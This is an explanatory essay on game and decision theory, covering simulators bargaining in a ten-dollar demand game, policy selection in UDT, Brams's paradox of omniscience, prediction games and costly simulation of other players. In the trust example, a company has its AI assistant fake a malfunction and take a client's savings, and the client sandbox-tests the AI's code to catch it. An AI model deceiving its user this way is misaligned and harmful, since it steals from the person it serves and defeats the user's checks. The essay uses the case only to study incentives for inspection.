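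If money is all that matters, though, the same argument favors demanding more than 5. A simulator that always writes 9 gets 9 dollars from each adjusting human and nothing from the others, so it averages $9r$. This beats the firm policy's $5r$ for every $r$ above zero, and beats yielding once $r$ exceeds 1/9. The reader's proposal of 5 therefore needs further support, such as a norm of fairness or the risk of meeting an opponent who has reasoned the same way and also insists on 9. How two such players should settle on a split is an open problem, as *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* explains for pairs of UDT agents.

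A simulator could also try to sort the humans it meets. Because it can run a person's reasoning on imaginary cases, it could check what they would write if they knew the simulator was firm. It would then hold to 5 against those who would write 5 and yield to those who would write 9 anyway. This earns $5r + (1-r)$, or $1+4r$, which is never less than it would earn by always holding firm or always yielding.

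But the sorting policy rewards stubbornness, since a human who writes 9 regardless gets 9 dollars and one who adjusts gets 5. Any human who understands the policy and can change their own habits would rather be stubborn, and as people switch, $r$ falls and the simulator's average returns to 1 dollar. Under the firm policy, a stubborn human gets nothing and so has a good reason to start adjusting.

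### Refusing some of the time

A firm simulator loses the whole sum whenever it meets a human who won't adjust. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a milder rule for the ultimatum game. The responder accepts any offer that seems fair and accepts a worse offer only with some probability, set so that the proposer gains nothing on average by offering less. Refusing every unfair offer would be too strict, because both players would get nothing if one thought the fair share was 5 dollars and the other thought it was 4.99.

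In the ten-dollar game, a simulator can follow this rule by randomising between yielding and writing 5. If it predicts a demand $m$ above 5, it yields with probability $a$. The human then averages $ma$, which is less than the 5 dollars they could have had for certain as long as

$$a < \frac{5}{m}.$$

These limits equal the accuracy thresholds for a simulator that falls back on 5 when it is wrong. Setting each probability slightly below its limit gives the following averages.

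| Human's demand | Simulator yields with probability | Human's average | Simulator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (an even split) | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| 7 | 0.71 | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| 8 | 0.62 | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| 9 | 0.55 | $4.95 | $0.55 |

A human who knows these probabilities and wants the highest average writes 5. One who writes 9 regardless still gets a deal 55 per cent of the time, and the simulator averages 55 cents from them where the firm policy would have earned nothing. Across all humans, it earns $5r + 0.55(1-r)$, which is more than the yielding policy's 1 dollar when

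$$r > \frac{1-0.55}{5-0.55} \approx 0.10.$$

Refusing 45 per cent of the time therefore halves the share of adjusting humans that the simulator needs.

| Share of humans who adjust | Yielding policy | Firm policy | Yielding to a 9 with probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.55 |
| 0.15 | $1.00 | $0.75 | $1.22 |
| 0.4 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $2.33 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

The milder rule earns more than the firm policy whenever some humans won't adjust, but those who do adjust must know accurately how likely the simulator is to yield, rather than just that it is firm. A human who thinks that the simulator yields to a 9 with probability 0.56 expects 5.04 dollars from writing 9, and so writes it. The simulator can leave more room for error in the human's estimate by yielding less often. At a probability of 0.4, the human's expected earnings from writing 9 are only 3.60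 dollars, and the rule earns more than yielding when $r$ exceeds 0.13.

The rule costs the simulator less when humans dislike risk, because it can yield more often and still deter them from writing 9. If a human values money in proportion to its square root, writing 9 is worse than writing 5 as long as the simulator yields with probability below about 0.75. A simulator that yields with probability 0.74 does better than one that always yields if more than about 6 per cent of humans switch from 9 to 5 in response.

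### Refusing a dollar that is already on the table

These averages come from a comparison made before the simulator predicts anything. Once it has predicted a demand of 9, refusing costs it a dollar, and some philosophers think it should therefore accept. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues that a person who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should obviously pay. People who never pay may rarely receive threats, but this person has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed. The example assumes that the blackmailer is very reliable but fallible, and that the victim is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal to future blackmailers.

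The reviewer admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, and then questions the claim that firm agents do better. Among agents facing the same threat, those who give in do better. In the ten-dollar game, a simulator facing a demand for 9 earns 1 dollar by yielding and nothing by holding to 5, whatever the value of $r$. Firm agents do better only if the comparison also counts the threats they never face. The reviewer accepts that counting these threats is reasonable, and that an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of encounters should do so. But whether the engineer should choose firmness then depends on the environment. People could punish agents for being firm, and an environment with $r$ below 0.2 is a mild example, because the humans in it give simulators nothing for holding firm.

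*On Functional Decision Theory* describes another way to build an agent that refuses, which is to change its preferences and keep its decision theory the same. Suppose a simulator follows CDT but would give up 1.50 dollars to avoid accepting less than half. Yielding to a 9 would bring it only 1 dollar, so it refuses. Yielding to an 8 would bring it 2 dollars, so it accepts. A human who knows this writes 8. For the simulator to refuse every demand above 5, its dislike of accepting less than half has to be worth more than 4 dollars. Such a simulator doesn't need a theory of policies or logical dependence, and it has no incentive to change its mind after predicting a 9.

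A proud simulator's earnings still depend on $r$. If it meets a human who writes 9 regardless, it earns no money, just like a firm simulator. Changing its tastes makes its refusal stable, but those tastes can affect what the human writes only if the human knows about them.

### The same problem with Newcomb's boxes

Most formal work on this difficulty in decision theory uses Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, called "agent simulates predictor". In it, the player can simulate the predictor but gets only $1,000, because the predictor foresees that the player will take both boxes.

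In Slepnev's formal model, the weaker party can make an accurate prediction because the two parties have different strengths. According to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the player has more processing power and the predictor has the stronger proof system. The player can find out what the predictor does by running it, while the predictor can prove what the player will do without running the player.

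In one version of the model, the player searches Peano arithmetic for a proof that one of its two actions earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true. It searches all ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and fills the closed box only if one of them shows that the player will take that box alone.

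The predictor's search is finite, so the player can reproduce it within Peano arithmetic. If the search ends with a full box, the player can prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, so it takes both. If it ends with an empty box, the best the player can prove is that taking both earns $1,000, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the player takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

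The result changes if the parties swap strengths, so that the player searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length and the predictor searches all the proofs of Peano arithmetic. The player's search is now finite, and ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so the player can prove that the predictor will expect it to take only the closed box if and only if it does so. It then finds a proof that taking only the closed box earns $1,000,000 and no proof of anything better, so it takes only that box. The predictor foresees this by following the player's search to its end, and the box is full.

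The swap shows that proof-based reasoning can get the million, but it changes the problem, because the player no longer has more computing power than the predictor. The player can't keep the extra computing power and add an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent. The predictor's system already proves that the player's is consistent, and if two systems each prove the other's consistency, both are inconsistent.

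### Stopping early so that the predictor can finish

A player with more computing power can choose not to use all of it. Contributors to LessWrong explored this in the limited predictor problem. The predictor runs the player's program for $N$ steps and assumes the player will take both boxes if the program hasn't finished. The player does well only if it decides within $N$ steps.

A player with a halting oracle finishes in a small number of steps because the oracle does the difficult computation instantly. An ordinary program can fail to finish in time even when $N$ is large. Suppose $N$ is a random number of about a million. The predictor's program has to contain $N$, which takes about 20 binary digits to write down. Any proof about the predictor has to quote that program, so the proof is at least 20 digits long. Searching through all 20-digit binary strings takes about a million tries,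 and by then the predictor has stopped. Choosing a larger random $N$ doesn't help, because it also makes the proof longer, and the time needed to find the proof grows in proportion to $N$.

The player can succeed if $N$ is huge but has a short description, such as $10^{10^{10^{10}}}$, because the proof can then stay short. The proposed program keeps track of its own running time so it can prove that it will finish before the predictor stops. If searching all proofs up to length $L$ takes about $10^{10^{L}}$ steps, the player finishes within this limit as long as the proof it needs is shorter than ten billion symbols.

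Without an oracle, a program also has to decide when it has searched enough and avoid the misleading proofs that come from false premises. The discussion of *a model of udt without proof limits* describes one solution. The agent accepts the first proofs it finds about what its actions lead to, then protects them against proofs that give the same actions different values. If it later found a proof that it would not take some action, it would take that action, so a sound system can't contain such a proof within the range the agent checks. According to the discussion, this range has to extend far beyond the length of the accepted proofs because a proof only slightly longer could give the same action a different value, and the agent would have no reason to trust the shorter proof more.

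These repairs work when the predictor waits for the player to finish and then responds to the result. A simulator in the ten-dollar game could likewise stop before working out what the human will write, and settle on 5. But stopping early helps only against a human who can follow the simulator's reasoning that far, and a human who writes 9 on hearsay will write it whether or not the simulator stops early.

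### Choosing a policy at an early stage

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a repair in which the agent keeps its computing power and uses it in two stages. The agent uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. The inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on the statements, and its probabilities become more reliable the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and lets the policy determine how to use the better probabilities.

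In Drescher's problem, the predictor has less computing time than the agent but more than the agent's short first stage requires. The predictor can therefore reproduce that stage and see which policy the agent has chosen. During the first stage, the agent doesn't know what is in the closed box, so it can treat the contents as depending on its policy. Its best policy is to take only the closed box, and it keeps to that policy after its longer calculation reveals the contents.

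How often the agent takes both boxes depends on how the predictor fills the closed one. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence that the agent will leave the open box, the agent takes only the closed box every time. If the predictor fills the closed box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to leave the open box, the agent can take both boxes just under 5 per cent of the time and average almost $1,000,050.

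A simulator in the ten-dollar game could give itself a minute to choose a policy and then an hour to simulate the human. Suppose it knows after a minute that 40 per cent of humans adjust, but doesn't yet know what this one will write. It will then hold to 5 rather than yield, because holding to 5 earns an average of 2 dollars and yielding earns 1. If the minute is long enough for it to foresee that this human will write 9, it will rate yielding above holding to 5, as proof-based UDT does. If the minute is too short for it to learn anything reliable about humans, it may choose a policy that doesn't suit any of the humans it meets.

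*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no rule for how long the first stage should last, and calls the method "just a dirty trick" for that reason. A shorter stage solves more problems of this kind, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies because it chooses using cruder beliefs. The results are also asymptotic. They describe what the agent and the predictor converge to over an infinite sequence of similar problems with ever more computing time, so they guarantee nothing about a human and a simulator who bargain once over ten dollars.

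## An all-knowing player in Chicken

Some LessWrong contributors thought Chicken was the closest match for the three-dollar demand game. Three decades earlier, the political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), had found that the simulator has the same difficulty in Chicken. He calls this the paradox of omniscience. In some games, a player who can foresee the opponent's choice does badly if the opponent knows about this foresight.

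In the second edition of *Superior Beings*, a book about theology, Brams (2007) asks how a being with powers such as omniscience and immortality would act differently from people, and he studies games between such a being and a person to find out. The paradox requires only that the being foresee the person's choice, so the being is a simulator with $p = 1$.

### Why the all-knowing driver swerves

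Each of the two drivers in Chicken can swerve or go straight, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The person's rank is listed first.

| | All-knowing driver swerves | All-knowing driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Person swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Person goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the person swerves, the all-knowing driver foresees it and goes straight, getting 4 instead of 3, and the person gets 2. If the person goes straight, the all-knowing driver foresees that too and swerves, getting 2 instead of 1, and the person gets 4. A person who knows this goes straight, and the all-knowing driver has to swerve.

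As in the ten-dollar game, the person needs no foresight, only a correct belief that the other driver has it and will give way. The all-knowing driver gets its second-worst outcome, while the person gets their best. Brams suggests that the worse outcome may be seen as a drawback of having information about the future.

### How close Chicken is to the demand game

Suppose the players of the ten-dollar game may write only 3 or 7. The human's payoff comes first.

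| | Simulator writes 3 | Simulator writes 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human writes 3** | $3, $3 | $3, $7 |
| **Human writes 7** | $7, $3 | $0, $0 |

Writing 7 corresponds to going straight, and the human writes 7 for the same reason that the person goes straight.

The payoffs differ from those in Chicken when both players write 3. A driver who swerves would much rather the other swerved too, but a player who writes 3 gets 3 dollars whatever the other writes. Two players who write 3 also leave 4 dollars unclaimed, so one could have had more without the other getting less, whereas when both drivers swerve, neither can do better unless the other does worse. The difference would disappear if the umpire split unclaimed money equally. Two players who wrote 3 would then get 5 dollars each, and the payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars would rank in the same order as in Chicken.

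The full ten-dollar game differs from Chicken in a more important way, because it has a stable even split. If the human writes 5, the simulator can do no better than write 5 as well, so a cautious human can get half the money from a simulator that best-responds. In Chicken, if the human swerves, the all-knowing driver does better by going straight, which leaves the cautious human with the second-worst outcome.

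### Six games out of seventy-eight

Brams checked how often the paradox occurs in games like Chicken, in which two players have two options each and neither is indifferent between any two outcomes. There are 78 such games, not counting those that differ only in how the players or their options are labelled. In 21 of them, one outcome is best for both players, which leaves 57 games with some conflict (Brams and Kilgour, 2017, *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*). Brams found the paradox in Chicken and five others, or about one conflict game in ten.

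In all six, neither player has a dominant strategy, meaning an option that is better whatever the other player does. According to Brams and Kilgour, all six also have two equilibria in which neither player randomises. The paradox arises because the knower's best response to each of the ordinary player's options leads to a different equilibrium, so the ordinary player chooses the one they prefer.

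Brams and Kilgour extend this reasoning to larger games with several equilibria. Someone facing a perfect predictor should find the equilibrium each of their options belongs to, and choose the option whose equilibrium gives them the most. If an option belongs to several equilibria, they should assume the predictor will pick the one it prefers. In the ten-dollar game, each demand from 0 to 9 belongs to exactly one equilibrium. A demand of 10 belongs to two, and the simulator gets nothing in either, so the human can't tell which one to expect. Among the demands from 0 to 9, the rule selects 9.

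Brams also mentions two games outside the six in which foresight hurts both players. The knower gets its next-worst outcome and the other player gets its next-best, although another outcome would be better for both. The following game, with Ann's rank listed first, fits that description when Ann has foresight.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes up** | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann goes down** | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |

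If Bob goes left, Ann foresees it and goes down, which is the worst outcome for him. If he goes right, she goes up, and he gets 3 and she gets 2. So he goes right. Both would prefer up and left, but Bob can't risk going left because Ann will know he has.

Suppose that Bob can foresee Ann's choice but she can't foresee his. If she goes up, he goes left and she gets 3. If she goes down, he goes right and she gets 1. So she goes up, and they reach the outcome that neither could reach before. Ann therefore does better when Bob can predict her than when she can predict Bob.

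### Letting the drivers move again

Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules. In his 1983 analysis, the players' choices produce only an initial outcome, and the players may then take turns changing their choices. He later developed this idea into the theory of moves. Macmillan Learning's textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* presents a version in which play starts from one of the four outcomes and either player may switch. The other may then respond, and they alternate until the player whose turn it is decides to stay or play returns to where it began. Players receive payoffs only from the final outcome, and each looks ahead to how the other will respond.

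Suppose the person has gone straight and the all-knowing driver has swerved, so the ranks are 4 for the person and 2 for the driver. The all-knowing driver can switch to going straight, which gives both of them their worst outcome, ranked 1. It is then the person's turn, and the person swerves because they prefer 2 to 1. The all-knowing driver now has its best outcome and stays there.

A person who sees this coming has a reason to swerve first, which leads to the compromise that both drivers rank 3. Neither driver then wants to leave it. If the person went back to going straight, the other driver would too, and the person would have to swerve to avoid the crash, ending up with 2.

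If the person moves first, the two drivers compromise. If the all-knowing driver moves first, it gets its best outcome. Macmillan Learning calls the ability to determine who moves first "order power". The person doesn't keep the 4 in either case, so the paradox disappears, but foresight about the person's original choice contributes nothing to this result. An ordinary driver who could look ahead and move again could avoid the paradox in the same way. Brams also describes a second paradox of omniscience, which affects six games and may not be resolved by further moves.

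The escape depends on the assumption that players can pass through the worst outcome without suffering its consequences. Two cars that have collided can't undo the crash. Macmillan Learning concedes this point for games in which the worst outcome is nuclear war, since nobody may survive to make the next move. The assumption suits a crisis that builds slowly, in which both sides can remain close to disaster for a while and still retreat.

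A one-shot demand game doesn't let players revise their demands. Nash's umpire holds them to what they wrote, so if the simulator changed its 3 to a 7, the demands would clash and both players would get nothing. Allowing further moves would make it a different game, and might still not produce a compromise. In the version with demands of 3 and 7, the simulator could raise its demand to 7 and wait for the human to come down to 3, which would give the simulator the larger share. The human would gain nothing by coming down first, because writing 3 pays 3 dollars either way.

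In *Game theory and omniscience*, the philosopher Jeff Jordan (2023) rejects Brams's resolution for "normal games", which are described by a single table of choices and payoffs, and argues that the paradox has no resolution in them. He also argues that at least one other divine property is a liability in these games. Omniscience can help, however, when players who each try to get the best outcome for the others would leave everyone worse off, because an omniscient player would avoid this. Jordan's conclusion about the paradox, rather than Brams's, applies to the demand game because its players write their numbers only once.

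### A predictor who punishes boldness

Brams and Kilgour study a predictor who is right with probability $p > 1/2$. The predictor has no dominant strategy and always plays the best response to its prediction. The other player knows $p$ but not the prediction, and chooses the strategy with the higher expected payoff.

One of their examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union could withdraw the missiles or maintain them, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missile sites. Analysts have often described the crisis as a game of Chicken, but Brams and Kilgour prefer the following ranks, which list the Soviet Union's rank first and treat the United States as the predictor.

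| | United States blockades | United States bombs |
|---|---|---|
| **Soviet Union withdraws** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Soviet Union maintains** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |

In Chicken, the predictor's best response to a bold opponent is to give way. Here the best response is to bomb, which gives the Soviet Union its worst outcome. If one treats the ranks as amounts, the Soviet Union can expect $3p + 2(1-p)$, or $2+p$, from withdrawing and $p + 4(1-p)$, or $4-3p$, from maintaining. Withdrawing is better when

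$$2+p > 4-3p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the United States predicts the Soviet Union's choice correctly 80 per cent of the time, the Soviet Union averages 2.8 by withdrawing and 1.6 by maintaining. When the Soviet Union withdraws, the United States also averages 2.8, because it blockades if its prediction is right and bombs needlessly if it is wrong. Without prediction, both sides randomise in the only equilibrium, and each averages 2.5. Both sides therefore gain from American prediction, and they gain more as it becomes more accurate.

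The threshold depends on how much the players care about each outcome, which ranks don't show. Let $G$ be what the predicted player gains from boldness when the prediction is wrong, and $L$ what they lose by it when the prediction is right. Caution is better when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Both amounts are 2 in the missile game. If keeping the missiles without being punished were worth 9 to the Soviet Union instead of 4, $G$ would be 7 and the United States would have to predict correctly more than 78 per cent of the time.

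A more accurate predictor makes boldness safer in Chicken, whereas it makes boldness more dangerous in the missile game. By the same calculation as before, going straight is worth $4p + (1-p)$ to the person and swerving is worth $2p + 3(1-p)$, so going straight is better when $p$ is above one half.

The choice between the two tables therefore matters a great deal, but the historical evidence for it is weak. Brams and Kilgour cite John F. Kennedy's offer to lift the blockade and give assurances against an invasion if the missiles were removed, which suggests that he didn't want to bomb an opponent who was withdrawing. For the other half of the ranking, they cite Robert Kennedy's statement, "If they did not remove those bases, we would remove them". But a government that was playing Chicken and would have backed down also had good reason to make that threat. Brams and Kilgour also acknowledge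 that the two sides exchanged messages throughout the crisis, so neither made a single independent choice, as the model assumes they did.

### Who gains in the eight prediction games

Brams and Kilgour find eight games, in two classes, in which a good enough predictor can bring about a cooperative outcome that is not an equilibrium. They call an outcome cooperative if each player ranks it best or next-best.

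| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of games** | 5 | 3 |
| **Equilibria without randomising** | None | One, worse for both players than cooperation |
| **Accuracy needed, treating ranks as amounts** | Above 1/2 | Above 3/4 |
| **Predictor's rank for the cooperative outcome** | 4 in three games, 3 in two | 4 in all three |
| **Other player's rank for it** | 3 | 3 |

The missile game belongs to Class I, as does Ann and Bob's game when Bob is the predictor. The predictor does at least as well as the other player in all eight games, but this follows from how Brams and Kilgour selected them. An accurate predictor already gives its best response, so if the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium, the other player must be able to gain by switching. That player therefore gets only their next-best outcome, while the predictor by definition gets at least its next-best. So the list shows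 that a player can benefit when the other player knows about its foresight, but not that it usually does.

In Class II, the predicted player has to give up a dominant strategy. Brams and Kilgour use one of these games to model the conflict between Iran and Israel before the 2015 nuclear agreement. They assume that Iran prefers to develop nuclear weapons whether or not Israel attacks. If Israel doesn't attack, Iran ranks developing at 4 and holding back at 3. If Israel attacks, Iran ranks developing at 2 and holding back at 1. Israel wants to attack only if Iran is developing weapons. If Israel predicts Iran's choice correctly with probability $p$, holding back is worth $3p + (1-p)$ to Iran and developing is worth $2p + 4(1-p)$, so Iran does better by holding back when $p$ is above 3/4.

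This calculation treats Iran's choice as evidence of what Israel has predicted. In the model, Israel predicts and acts before Iran chooses, so Iran can't affect either. If Iran followed causal decision theory, it would develop the weapons however accurate Israel was, because developing is better for Iran whatever Israel has done. Brams and Kilgour recognise this conflict, compare it to Newcomb's problem, and assume that the predicted player chooses by expected payoff. Their Class II results therefore hold for a player who reasons evidentially, or who can still influence the prediction.

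Cooperation in both classes also requires the predictor to keep acting on its predictions. An American government that knew how the Soviet Union ranked the outcomes and had worked through the missile game could conclude that the Soviet Union would withdraw. It would then do better to ignore any contrary prediction and always blockade. But if the Soviet Union expected a blockade whatever it did, it would keep the missiles. Brams and Kilgour avoid this problem by assuming that the predictor follows its prediction and may not know the other player's payoffs.

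## A player who can pay to simulate the other

In the games so far, the simulator has had no choice about simulating. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets a player choose whether to pay to simulate the other, so a player who can predict may still decide it isn't worth the price.

Their model starts from any game in which two players each choose from a finite list of actions. One of them, the simulator, gets an extra action, which is to pay a cost $c$, learn what the other player will do, and play the best response. If $u_1(a,b)$ is the simulator's payoff when it plays $a$ and the other plays $b$, then

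$$u_1(\text{simulate},b) = \max_a u_1(a,b) - c.$$

The player who can be simulated doesn't know whether the other will pay to simulate. The option to simulate therefore adds one row to the payoff table, and the enlarged table has Nash equilibria like any other. In the model, a simulation is never wrong, it reveals even the result of a coin the simulated player tosses, and the simulator always best-responds to what it finds.

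### Where looking helps both sides

Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI assistant. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble could instruct the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble shares some of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in a sandbox and see what it will do. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are as follows.

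| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate (the bottom row), she walks out in every equilibrium and both get nothing. If she can, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble's AI defects 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Trusting blindly earns her 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and simulating earns her 0.93 × 18 − 0.07 × 7 = 16.25. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150 × 1/6 = 25 by defecting. Neither can do better by changing strategy. On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, though walking out is still an equilibrium.

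In this kind of equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 at any price below $20,000. That frequency leaves Bobble indifferent, and it doesn't depend on the price because Bobble doesn't pay the programmer. The price does affect how often Bobble's AI defects, which it does with probability $c/100$.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can help both players in a class of games like Alice and Bobble's. In these games, if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Bobble would commit to cooperating, which is what Alice wants. The demand game is not in this class, because a human who could publicly commit would commit to demanding 9.

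### Ten dollars with a simulator that always looks

Suppose each player may write only 1, 5 or 9. The simulator chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Human writes 1 | Human writes 5 | Human writes 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator writes 1** | $1, $1 | $1, $5 | $1, $9 |
| **Simulator writes 5** | $5, $1 | $5, $5 | $0, $0 |
| **Simulator writes 9** | $9, $1 | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| **Simulator simulates** | $9 − c, $1 | $5 − c, $5 | $1 − c, $9 |

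If the simulator has to simulate, only the bottom row matters. The human writes 9, as before, and the simulator gets $1 minus the cost of the simulation.

A subsidy has the same effect. Suppose someone pays the simulator 10 cents to look. Looking then earns 10 cents more than the best any other row could earn, whatever the human writes. The simulator can decline but never has a reason to, so a human who knows this writes 9, and the simulator ends up with $1.10. If the players would otherwise have split the money evenly, the subsidy would have to be at least $4 to leave the simulator no worse off.

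Kovařík and colleagues point out that in Chicken and similar games, subsidised simulation removes both the equilibrium that favours the simulator and the wasteful one in which both players randomise. As with a reputation for predicting, how much the simulator loses depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

### When looking costs something

If simulating the human costs any amount $c > 0$, the three exact splits (9–1, 5–5 and 1–9) are all equilibria again. When the human is going to write 9, 5 or 1, the simulator gets 1, 5 or 9 dollars by writing the number that brings the total to 10, and $c$ less if it pays to simulate first. So in these equilibria the simulator never simulates, and the human can't gain by changing their number because the simulator's number doesn't depend on it.

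For costs below 80 cents, there is also an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes pays to simulate the human. The human writes 9 with probability $c$, where $c$ is the cost in dollars, and 5 otherwise. The simulator pays to simulate with probability 5/9 and otherwise writes 5.

The human is willing to mix 5 and 9 because both earn 5 dollars on average. Writing 5 always earns 5 dollars. Writing 9 earns 9 dollars if the simulator looks, which happens with probability 5/9, and nothing otherwise, so it averages 9 × 5/9 = 5 dollars. Writing 1 earns only 1 dollar.

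The simulator earns $5-5c$ on average by writing 5 without simulating. Simulating helps only when the human has written 9, in which case the simulator earns 1 dollar instead of nothing. This happens with probability $c$, so the average gain from simulating is $c$, exactly what it costs. Writing 9 earns nothing against either number. Writing 1 always earns 1 dollar, which is less than $5-5c$ as long as $c$ is below 0.8. On average, the human earns 5 dollars and the simulator earns $5-5c$.

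| Cost of looking | Human writes 9 | Demands clash | Simulator's average | Human's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 1% | 0.4% | $4.95 | $5.00 |
| $0.10 | 10% | 4.4% | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| $0.50 | 50% | 22% | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| $0.75 | 75% | 33% | $1.25 | $5.00 |

As in the trust game, a lower price changes the simulated player's behaviour but not the simulator's. The cheaper simulation is, the less often the human demands 9. The 5/9 equals the accuracy threshold for a simulator that falls back on 5 when its prediction fails, because a human who demands 9 gets the same payoff whether the simulator failed to predict it or never simulated.

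Without simulation, the three-number game has a similar but more wasteful equilibrium. The human writes 9 with probability 4/5 and 5 otherwise, while the other player writes 1 with probability 5/9 and 5 otherwise. The human averages 5 dollars and the other player 1. When simulation is cheap, the equilibrium above replaces this one, and the other player simulates the human in the cases where it would otherwise have written 1 without simulating. By this comparison, the option to simulate helps the other player.

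If the players may write any whole number, and the simulator blocks the deal when it sees a 10, the same construction works for any $k$ from 1 to 8 and any cost of $c$ dollars below 50 cents. The human writes 9 with probability $c$ and $k$ otherwise. The simulator looks with probability $k/9$ and writes $10-k$ otherwise. The human averages $k$ dollars and the simulator $(10-k)(1-c)$. With $k=1$, for example, the simulator averages $9-9c$. So even when looking has a price, who gets more depends on the split the players expect, as it does when neither can simulate.

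### Being able to decline

A simulator that pays a cent to look can average $4.95, while one that receives a cent for looking gets $1.01. The subsidized simulator can't credibly decline to look, so the human can safely demand $9, knowing that the simulator will see the demand and ask for only $1. If looking costs a cent, demanding $9 is risky, because a simulator that expects a demand of $5 may write 5 without checking and leave the human with nothing.

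When simulation is free, the even split is still an equilibrium, since a simulator that is certain the human will write 5 gains nothing by looking. But if there is any chance that the human will write a different number by mistake, looking is strictly better, and a human who expects the simulator to look writes 9. A small price protects the even split from such mistakes. For example, if the human writes 9 by mistake once in a thousand games, looking is worth a tenth of a cent, so the simulator won't pay more than that to look.

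In some other games, the freedom to decline protects the simulator less well. In the following example from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with left whatever the simulator does, so without simulation the column player goes left, and the simulator plays down and gets 2. Suppose the simulator can now simulate the column player, which lowers its payoff by 0.1. The old equilibrium remains, but there is a new one in which the simulator simulates half the time and plays up otherwise, while the column player goes right 95 per cent of the time. The column player then averages 2 and the simulator only 0.95, so the new equilibrium is worse for the simulator. In the ten-dollar game, by contrast, the split that gives the simulator a dollar is an equilibrium even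 without simulation.

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password, which the other could try to guess to steal the money. Nobody would try to guess among 456,976 possible passwords, but a partner who can cheaply simulate the owner's choice will steal. The owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so each loses the 100 they would have earned. Both would be better off if the partner could credibly promise not to simulate.

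### Would the simulator really not look?

A human who writes 9 and counts on the simulator to notice is like a leader who acts first and whose action a follower can observe. Economists had already studied this kind of leader. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reviews two of their results. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that if the follower's observation is even slightly noisy, the leader gains nothing from moving first in any equilibrium without randomising. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that the same is true if the follower has to pay even a tiny amount to observe. Morgan and Vardy (2013) extended this to several standard models of competition between firms, where a small observation cost gives the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower could not observe at all.

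Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer doubt that the leader's advantage is so fragile in practice. The follower refuses to pay only because it is completely certain what the leader will do. Real followers are never that certain, so they will pay something to find out, which gives the leader a reason to commit.

Their objection applies to the ten-dollar game. Suppose one human in ten is obstinate and writes 9 whatever the opponent does, and that looking costs 5 cents. If the simulator expects everyone else to write 5, looking is worth 10 cents, because one time in ten it gets a dollar instead of nothing. So it looks every time. The other humans realise this and write 9 as well. The simulator then knows that everyone writes 9, so it writes 1 without paying to look. This is the only equilibrium left when demands are limited to the three numbers. The split that gives the simulator 9 dollars fails in the same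 way. The equilibria in which it sometimes looks also fail, because they need the human to write 9 only 5 per cent of the time, and the obstinate humans already bring that to at least 10 per cent.

If simulating costs 15 cents, the even split survives. The simulator writes 5 without checking, loses the deal with the obstinate tenth of humans, and averages $4.50, so it is better off with the higher price. In general, the simulator will write 5 without checking only if the price exceeds one dollar times the share of obstinate humans.

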